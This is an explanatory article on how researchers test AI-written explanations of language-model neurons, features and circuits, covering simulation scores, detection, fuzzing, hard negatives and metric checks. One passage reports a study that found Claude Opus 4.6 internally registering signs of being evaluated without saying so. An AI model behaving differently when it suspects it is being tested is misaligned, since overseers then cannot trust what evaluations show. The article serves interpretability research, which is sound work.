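# How machine-generated explanations of AI systems are tested when no ground truth exists

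## What the explanations claim and why they cannot be checked directly

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses one AI system to explain another in ordinary language. The system being explained, called the subject model, is usually a large language model, a network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers can print out every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled and there are far too many to work through by hand. Researchers therefore use a second model, the explainer, which receives evidence about the subject model and writes a sentence or a paragraph about it.

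Researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with, so they rely on substitute tests. They check whether the explanation helps predict what a part of the model does, and whether changing that part has the expected effect. They also check whether another model can rebuild an internal state from its description, whether a reader can predict the subject model's answers to altered prompts, whether the explainer finds mechanisms that researchers planted, and whether experts agree with the explanation. Many of these tests need an additional model, the scorer, which reads the explanation and makes predictions that researchers use to compute a score.

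### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token, revises that list in layer after layer, and uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Attention heads revise the list by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks (often called MLPs) transform the list at each token separately. A neuron is a single position inside a feed-forward block. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active on an input when its value is above zero.

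Neurons make awkward objects to describe. One neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text, and the usual account is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore often train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in more convenient units. It takes an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

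x̂ = Vf + c

Here the autoencoder learns W, V, b and c, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The list f is much longer than x, with one entry for each item, or feature, in a learned dictionary. Each entry is how strongly that feature is active. The second line rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the active features. Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping most of f at zero. Older designs encourage zeros with a penalty on the size of f, whereas *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

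The dictionaries are large. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers from the open model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Typically, fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active on any one input.

Nobody chooses what an autoencoder's features stand for. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training rewards only reconstruction from a few active features, so an autoencoder full of unreadable features would do just as well. A person or a model names each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active.

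### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of explanation is a label for a unit (one neuron or one feature). The explainer receives passages on which the unit was strongly active and writes what they have in common, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presented labels that GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.

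Explaining a circuit is more ambitious. A circuit is a group of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that together carry out some task, and the explanation has to include what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a small two-layer network that computes, at each point in a sequence, what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". In a correct explanation, a feed-forward block in one layer marks every "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Software can now locate circuits fairly efficiently, but working out what the components do is still mostly manual, so Khan and colleagues tried giving that work to agents, which are models that design and run their own experiments.

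The explainer can also describe a model's internal state, meaning everything in one activation at one moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a copy of a model to turn such activations into short fragments of English. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a verse about an animal and a likely rhyme on "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line.

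Other explanations address why a model behaved as it did. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was really Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to form the explanation that the model had inferred this from weak cues. In other cases, the subject model answers a question and then gives its own reasons in free text.

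### The "stop" feature

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for labelling features, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it. The example is based on a real case, a "don't stop" neuron. In OpenAI's technical paper, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering the neuron and with first noticing that the machine-written explanations were too broad.

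Suppose researchers have 1,000 test items, each a token in its context. In 20 items the token is "stop", and in 5 of those 20 it follows "don't" or "won't". The feature is active only on these 5. An explainer that is given only a few of the active passages may label the feature "the word stop", because that word appears in all of them. The label fits all 5 active items, but it also fits 15 on which the feature is inactive.

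An explainer can also produce a label that is too narrow, such as "stop after don't", which leaves out the items with "won't". The broad label is more troublesome because it is so nearly right. Anyone who used it to sort the 1,000 items into active and silent would be correct on 985. Gao and colleagues report that an explanation covering every "stop" scored high on the test devised by Bills and colleagues. They add that such failures become more severe as autoencoders grow, because larger dictionaries hold rarer and more specific features.

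### When a unit is active, what it carries and what it does

Even the right label for the "stop" feature could be read in several ways. If a neuron is labelled "full stops", this may mean that it is active on full stops, that its activation carries the information that a sentence has ended, or that it causes something in the output, such as a capital letter on the next word. OpenAI gives nearly the same example as a limitation of its own method. GPT-4's labels covered only the text on which a neuron was active, and a neuron active on full stops could help produce a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences.

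*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) states two of these readings precisely. The observational reading is that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept in the label, and only on those. The interventional reading is that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept affects the model's behavior through that neuron.

A unit can have a clear effect even when its activity shows no visible pattern. EleutherAI describes a feature in the model Pythia that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer, a Llama model, at first found nothing of interest in it. The feature raises the probability that the next token will be "she", "her" or "herself", and EleutherAI says its true explanation is that it promotes gendered pronouns. A scorer that tried to match this explanation to the passages on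 which the feature is active would fail.

Determining what information a state carries is harder still. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could suspect it was being tested without saying so. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often once the researchers had rewritten the tests to look more realistic. They conclude that their method can detect awareness that the model does not express. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that the experiments show this state to be a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or the format of benchmark questions would have shifted in the same way. They seem to be right, since the manipulations support a claim about what the state varies with, but none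 of them tested whether it is a belief.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can run the subject model on any text and record exactly where a feature is active, so they know all the activations for the 1,000 items above. But they have no correct explanation to compare with the explainer's.

Unlike a machine that people designed, a language model has no plans to check an explanation against. Training adjusts its numbers automatically, and no engineer decides what a given neuron is for. What a neuron responds to may not match any idea a person would think to write down. OpenAI raises the possibility that some neurons stand for concepts people have no words for. Others may follow boundaries that look arbitrary. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which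 had its own feature.

Human labels do not solve the problem, because they are guesses too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to sort features and their explanations into five categories, such as well explained or noisy. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 33 features had final labels from more than one expert, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that competent people can read the same data differently.

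Explanations of a model's reasons are even harder to check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether such an explanation is correct, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. People can say what would have been a good reason for the answer, but that may not be the model's reason. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions the HateExplain dataset, in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their own decisions about a text, and researchers can compare a model's highlighted words with theirs. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this comparison shows whether the model appears to reason as people do. If the model reached its answer another way, the correct explanation would be different. The survey notes that free-text explanations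 lack even this kind of ground truth.

There may also be several correct answers. Haklay and colleagues point out that equally valid explanations can differ in framing and level of abstraction. In the case of the Russian replies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues eventually found faulty training data that paired English translations of foreign-language prompts with untranslated replies. "The model took the user for a Russian speaker" and "the training data paired English prompts with Russian replies" can both be true, but a grader whose answer key contained only one of them would mark the other wrong.

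### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers and faithful if it is true of what the model represents or computes. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language research after finding that many papers conflated the two. As an example of the harm that can follow, they describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program reached it. "The word stop" is a milder example, an explanation that is short, sensible and consistent with every active passage but wrong about the feature.

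An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed grounds for its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning.

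According to Feldhus and Kopf, the free-text explanations that language models write are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful. The wording of these explanations also changes with the prompt and the choice of explainer.

Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. A short description of a complicated process has to leave something out, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. The broad "stop" label, for example, is accurate everywhere except on the word "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

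### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A test that used only the 5 active items and the 980 items with other words would also be reliable but not valid. It would give the label "the word stop" a perfect score every time because it would leave out the 15 items on which the label fails.

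Explanations can be unreliable because repeated runs of the same procedure give different results. Haklay and colleagues had an agent explain the attention heads of a circuit, then had a model group the heads by function. They repeated the whole procedure to get fifteen groupings for each task and scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how similarly the heads within a group behaved. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the groupings averaged −0.02 and the best scored 0.30, while a grouping published by human experts scored 0.16. Someone who ran the system only once could have concluded either that it beat the experts or that it had found nothing.

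Validity is harder to establish, since the obvious method is to compare the test's results with the truth, which is unavailable here. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because each substitute test rests on its own assumptions and the conclusions can change between tasks or models. Kim and colleagues note that tests can disagree about the same explanation, and that explainers often contradict one another about the same feature.

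They respond by looking for consensus across three explainers and three tests, much as social scientists have several people code the same interview. They treat agreement as a proxy for reliability but warn that it may come from biases the explainers share. Three explainers that had read the same passages where the feature is active could all write "the word stop", and their agreement would not reveal the 15 items on which the feature is inactive.

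## Simulation: predicting a unit's activity from its description

A good explanation of a unit should let a reader who has never seen the unit's activations predict them. Bills and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, a second copy of GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

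### From a neuron to a score

The subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the researchers ran 60,000 random 64-token passages from the model's training data through it and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five passages with the highest single activations. The lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, instead give 50,000 passages and the top 20. The explainer read the chosen passages one token to a line, with each token's activation beside it as a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

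The scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, received this description and some new passages. Its prompt began with worked examples for other neurons, and every activation in the new passages was replaced by the word "unknown". The scorer did not have to write anything, because the researchers could read off the probability that it gave at each position to each number from 0 to 10. They rescaled these eleven probabilities to add up to 1 and took the average:

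sᵢ = Σₖ k · pᵢ(k), for k from 0 to 10

Here pᵢ(k) is the probability that the scorer assigns to the number k at token i, and sᵢ is the predicted activation. If the scorer assigns 10% to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the predicted activation is 1.1. Averaging lets the prediction reflect uncertainty. When it is unclear whether a token fits the description, the prediction can be 5 instead of 0 or 10.

These predictions are on a scale from 0 to 10, while the real activations are in the neuron's own units. Calibration converts the predictions to those units, for instance by halving each one. Stretching or shifting all the predictions together doesn't change a correlation, but calibration matters for a stricter test that Bills and colleagues also tried. They replaced the real activations in the running model with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. An explanation scored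 1 if the output stayed the same and 0 if the predictions did no better than holding the neuron at its average. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this test was too resource-intensive to use widely, and that Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable substitute.

The simulation score itself is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, and ā and s̄ are the averages of the real and predicted activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The sums run over the tokens of all the scored passages together. A neuron is often silent for a whole passage, and on that passage alone the formula would divide zero by zero.

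### The choice of passages

Random passages are often a poor test of a label because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, ten random passages of 64 tokens have only about a 6% chance of containing any activation, so there would usually be nothing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason to rely mainly on a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron with several unrelated triggers may have no simple description, and focusing on its strongest activations lets researchers judge the method as if that problem were already solved.

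Bills and colleagues also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of passages that activate the neuron most strongly and passages drawn at random. The top passages guarantee some activity to predict. The neuron is mostly inactive on the random passages, so including them lowers the score of a label that predicts activity everywhere.

How well this works depends on which silent passages turn up. Take the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and count each of the 1,000 test items as 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. The feature is active on 5 items, a share of 0.005. The label "the word stop" predicts activity on 20, a share of 0.02, and these include all 5 of the active ones. The formula gives

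r = (0.005 − 0.005 × 0.02) / √(0.005 × 0.995 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.50

Without the 15 items on which it is wrong, the same label scores 1.0 on the remaining 985.

Suppose 3 of the 5 active items have "don't" and 2 have "won't". The narrower label "stop after don't" then scores about 0.77 on both the full set and the reduced one, because it made no mistakes on the removed items. So the narrow label scores higher than the broad one on 1,000 items and lower on 985, although neither the labels nor the feature has changed, since the choice of passages determines which errors affect the score.

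A mixed sample gives a score in between. If researchers keep all 5 active items and add 100 of the 995 silent ones at random, they will include one or two of the misleading uses of "stop" on average. The broad label scores 0.91 with one in the sample and 0.84 with two. About one sample in five contains none, and the label then gets a perfect score.

EleutherAI argues that simulation gives too much weight to recall, the share of active items that a label covers, and too little to precision, the share of covered items that are active. The broad label has perfect recall but 25% precision. Most of this bias seems to come from the sample, since the correlation falls by half when all 15 misleading items are included.

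### What the scores looked like on GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's 307,200 labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that their predictions accounted for about 64% or more of the variation in the tested activations. It added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. Even the broad "stop" label's score of 0.50 is well above that average. Atkinson and Feucht also reported that scores fell in deeper layers and in larger subject models.

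Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, so the explainer was partly responsible for the low scores, but the neurons were probably a bigger problem. Bills and colleagues also searched for units that were easier to explain, allowing any weighted combination of neurons in the layer. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to bring the activations closer to the scorer's predictions, and repeated the cycle. The resulting combinations in layer 10 averaged 0.718, higher than roughly 98.5% of the neurons. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could write predictive labels when there was something simple to describe, but weaker evidence about GPT-2, because the search selected combinations for their scores and GPT-2 may not use them.

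The scores also depend on the scorer. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 because OpenAI's public interface did not provide its token probabilities, so they used a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still wrote the labels, using the original prompt. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.12, and neurons whose published score was above 0.35 averaged only 0.23. The weaker scorer must explain some of that drop. Some of it is also expected because these neurons were selected for their high scores, a few of which will have been high by chance.

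Five of the paper's authors also rated labels for neurons from this higher-scoring group, looking at the activations and without knowing which prompt had produced which label. They gave GPT-4's labels an average of about 4.4 out of 5. Evidently, an informed reader can think a label is very good even when it leads to rather poor predictions. Still, Bills and colleagues found that people preferred explanations with higher scores. They had checked this because they worried that an explainer and a scorer might come to share a code that no human could read. Neither result shows that a neuron affects the model's output in the way its label suggests. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the most confident of these labels by intervention, it found little or no causal effect.

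### An illusion in the top passages

Two years before GPT-4 labelled any neurons, researchers at Google had trouble with top passages while labelling neurons by hand. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the final list as a neuron. When they fed the model questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. "Questions about song titles" would have been a natural label for the neuron.

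Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples described historical events and began with a date, such as one about an air battle on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each of the three collections suggested a clear concept that was inconsistent with the other two.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators looked at sets of ten top sentences from four collections, mixed with sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions in activation space, so a convincing set of top examples is no sign that a unit is special.

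The patterns arise partly because the model gives similar sentences similar activations. When one sentence lies far out in some direction, others like it tend to lie there too, and readers take what they have in common for the meaning of the neuron. A different collection of sentences fills a different region of the activation space, so a different cluster activates the neuron most. A simple classifier could tell from the activations alone which collection most sentences came from. Some patterns may have been imaginary, since the annotators varied a good deal in how readily they saw one.

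Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some patterns that held across datasets, though these were a small part of what any single dataset seemed to show. They sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce in all four. The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

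A simulation test would miss this illusion if its scoring passages came from the same collection as the passages shown to the explainer. The label "questions about song titles" could predict neuron 221's activity quite well on Quora and be useless on Wikipedia. OpenAI took its passages from GPT-2's training data, which is much more varied than Quora questions, but it similarly warns that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not establish how common the illusion is among GPT-2's neurons, because they studied whole sentences and left activations on single tokens for later research.

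### Wider samples and revised labels

One remedy is to show the explainer more than the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network. The inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different, and nobody could reliably guess them from the strongest ones. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

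EleutherAI compared labels written from a feature's top passages with labels written from passages sampled across its whole range of activation. On GPT-2 features, the top passages led to labels that were too narrow, and the wider samples did better. Some of that advantage comes from the test, which also sampled the whole range and so used passages similar to those behind the wider-sample labels. Wider sampling also corrects only one of the two mistakes in the "stop" example. An explainer that reads more of the active passages is more likely to encounter "won't" as well as "don't", but it will never be shown a "stop" on which the feature is inactive.

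An explainer needs counterexamples to correct a label that is too broad. For example, if a neuron labeled "the word stop" did not activate on "the bus will stop here", that sentence would be enough to reveal the mistake. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its own labels, recorded the neurons' activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the labels. The revised labels scored higher.

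*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of revision in a loop. One agent drafts a broad explanation, others split it into separate concepts (between two and six per neuron on average), and a last agent repeatedly rewrites the label for each concept, using the scores of its earlier attempts. In three open models, the average correlation was 0.33 to 0.60 before the rewriting and rose to 0.39 to 0.66 after it, depending on the model and layer. Most of the gain came within five rounds.

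These figures are hard to compare with the 0.147 from 2023. Liu and colleagues score each concept on passages where it strongly activates the neuron, which is an easier test than one with many passages where the neuron is inactive. The last agent also tries to raise this correlation, so an increase is unsurprising. Finally, they pool chatbot conversations with web pages, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues would have wanted to see whether a label found in one held up in the other.

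Correlation scoring is also used for image models, for which Oikarinen and Weng replaced the language-model scorer with one that judges how well a picture matches a description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) then chose correlation as the most reliable measure for a study with human raters, and criticised most earlier evaluations for looking only at top inputs, which measures only recall. The raters judged 180 images for each of 100 neurons in each of two networks. In an automated round before the human study, the best of eight labelling methods averaged only 0.24 on one network and 0.30 on the other, so low scores are evidently not limited to GPT-2 or to the explainers of 2023.

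The main practical objection to simulation is its price. The scorer has to predict the unit's activity at every token, and in EleutherAI's setup it needed a prompt of about 24,000 tokens to score five passages. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features would have cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

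## Detection, fuzzing and generated examples

Much of the work in simulation is predicting zeros, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses less demanding tests. They treat an explanation as a classifier that should help a reader separate the passages that activate a feature from those that don't. Researchers were still using the paper's two main tests, detection and fuzzing, in late 2026.

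### What the scorer reads and answers

In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and five passages of 32 tokens each, then returns a 1 for every passage it expects to activate the feature and a 0 for the rest. One example in the prompt uses the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. Nothing in the passages shows which token activated the feature. The number of passages that activate the feature varies between groups, so the scorer cannot work by elimination.

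Fuzzing tests explanations on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In correct items, the marked tokens are those on which the feature was active. Incorrect items use other passages that activate the feature, but with random inactive tokens marked. An explanation that captures only the topic of the passages can therefore do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

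Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Randomly assigned explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, about what guessing would give, while real explanations had medians of around 0.75.

Both tests take less compute than simulation because the scorer writes only one digit per passage. Researchers can therefore test passages from the whole activation range instead of concentrating on the strongest activations. Detection is also easier for the scorer, which doesn't have to find the right token. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection, so detection scores are not a close substitute for simulation scores.

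### Counting the errors

Four counts describe how well an explanation works as a classifier. True positives (TP) are active items that the explanation covers, and false negatives (FN) are active items that it misses. False positives (FP) are silent items that it wrongly covers, and true negatives (TN) are silent items that it correctly leaves out. The usual measures are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

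recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the explanation's accuracy on active items and its accuracy on silent items.

In the "stop" example, the label "the word stop" has 5 true positives, 15 false positives, 980 true negatives and no false negatives. The narrower label "stop after don't" matches 3 of the 5 active items and has no false positives.

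| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy, all 1,000 items | Balanced accuracy, 5 active and 15 misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the full set, the broad label scores far higher than the narrow one on balanced accuracy, but the narrow label scores higher on F1. Balanced accuracy compares the broad label's 15 errors with the 995 silent items, of which they are about 1.5%, while F1 compares them with the 20 items the label covers, of which they are 75%.

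Detection has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. When half the test passages are active and half are random silent ones, the share of correct answers estimates balanced accuracy on the whole collection. If researchers matched the 5 active items with 5 random silent ones, there would be a 93% chance of drawing none of the 15 misleading items, in which case "the word stop" would get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues point out this problem. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random silent passage will rarely contain the word in question and therefore cannot show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in a particular context.

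The remedy is to include hard negatives, silent passages that closely resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features but not the one under test. Features count as similar if they have similar decoder directions, meaning that they add nearly the same list of numbers to the rebuilt activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 of these hard negatives per feature, alongside 50 random silent passages.

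Hard negatives can reverse the ranking of two labels, as the last column of the table shows. With the 15 misleading items as the only negatives, "the word stop" does no better than guessing. That score would be a poor guide to ordinary text, where the label is right 98.5% of the time. It therefore makes sense to report results on random and hard negatives separately. The search for similar features can also miss important cases. It would find "the bus will stop here" only if the dictionary contained a similar feature that is active on that sentence.

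Fuzzing is even less likely to expose this mistake. All its passages come from text that activates the feature, so nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the broad label would accept the items that mark "stop", reject those that mark some other word, and be right almost every time.

### Thinning and padding the labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for this kind of bias. They first showed that evaluations from 19 earlier studies, covering both language and image models, share a common form. Each compares a unit's activation on every input with labels for whether the explanation's concept is present in that input. The evaluations differ in their measure, their inputs, the source of their concept labels, and whether they use whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens.

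Oikarinen and colleagues then took the correct concept for a unit and randomly deleted half of its positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In a separate test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. It had to pass both on real units in eight settings and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

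Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of items that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are at least one of the two) passed both checks. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC (the probability that a random active input gets a higher prediction than a random silent one) failed when the labels were padded. Precision failed when the labels were thinned. Ordinary accuracy and rank correlation failed both checks.

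The main reason is that most units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on a share p of inputs and the explanation is perfect. Doubling the positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by

p / (2 · (1 − p))

which is only about 0.0005 when p is 0.001. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 however rare the unit is. When units were active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the padding check.

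Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed the padding check on the top-and-random samples that Bills and colleagues had used for GPT-2, where the score dropped for only 60% of real units. The choice of passages can make a sound measure fail, as it did in the "stop" example. Hard negatives can compensate for a weak measure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports AUC, which fails the padding check on random data but can still reveal a broad label when many of the silent passages are misleading.

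Real explanations rarely go wrong at random. A label that is too broad usually adds related things, as when it covers all animals instead of just dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the padding check with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They consider passing both checks necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

They also used units whose function was already known, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Balanced accuracy had failed the padding check but reached 0.80, almost the same as F1. This may be because most of the wrong candidates were unrelated to the correct label, and balanced accuracy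 has trouble only with labels that are slightly too broad.

### Generating inputs from the explanation

The test can also run in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting which existing inputs activate a unit, researchers can generate new inputs that match the explanation and see whether the unit responds. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, did this for image models. A text-to-image model draws a set of pictures from a neuron's label, and the researchers record the neuron's activation on these and on a control set of ordinary photographs. They then compute

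AUC = the share of (control, generated) pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more

MAD = (average activation on generated pictures − average on controls) / standard deviation on controls

The first measure is 0.5 if the neuron's activations do not distinguish the two sets. The second, the mean activation difference, also reflects how strongly the neuron responds. *LINE* (2026) still describes the method as a benchmark for labels in vision models.

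Kopf and colleagues tested the method on output neurons whose classes they knew. Correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 across four networks, while random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on hidden neurons. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from chance. But it often produced labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so its low scores may partly reflect the generator's limits. Another method, INVERT, chooses labels by maximizing AUC, which may have given it an advantage here.

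Generated inputs can reveal that a label is too broad but not that it is too narrow, the reverse of detection with random negatives. Sentences written from the label "the word stop" would probably include some that don't activate the feature, such as "the bus will stop here", which would reveal the mistake. Sentences written from "stop after don't" would all activate the feature, so the test would not show that "won't stop" also activates it.

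Oikarinen and colleagues explain this with their thinning check. A generated test treats the new inputs as positive examples and all control inputs as negative, even though some control inputs also contain the concept. Researchers therefore choose measures that missing labels don't affect much, and both measures in *CoSy* fail the thinning check. Oikarinen and colleagues favor combining the two directions, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did by measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text.

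*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports several measures separately so that the pattern of scores can help identify the problem. To measure clarity, an evaluating model writes passages based on the description. *FADE* then compares the unit's activations on these passages with its activations on random natural passages, using |2 · AUC − 1|. A low score means that the description is wrong or isn't precise enough for someone to write text that activates the unit.

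Responsiveness and purity use natural text. The evaluating model reads passages from different parts of the unit's activation range and rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. The researchers discard the passages rated partly present. On the rest, responsiveness is |2 · AUC − 1| and purity is average precision, which drops when passages without the concept also activate the unit strongly. Low purity therefore suggests that the unit also responds to other things. For the last measure, faithfulness, the researchers change the unit's activation and look for the concept in the model's output.

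One of their examples, a feature much like the "stop" feature, is active on the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, presumably because few of the natural passages in the test mention an ordinary belt. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will usually write about clothing. Another feature reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity.

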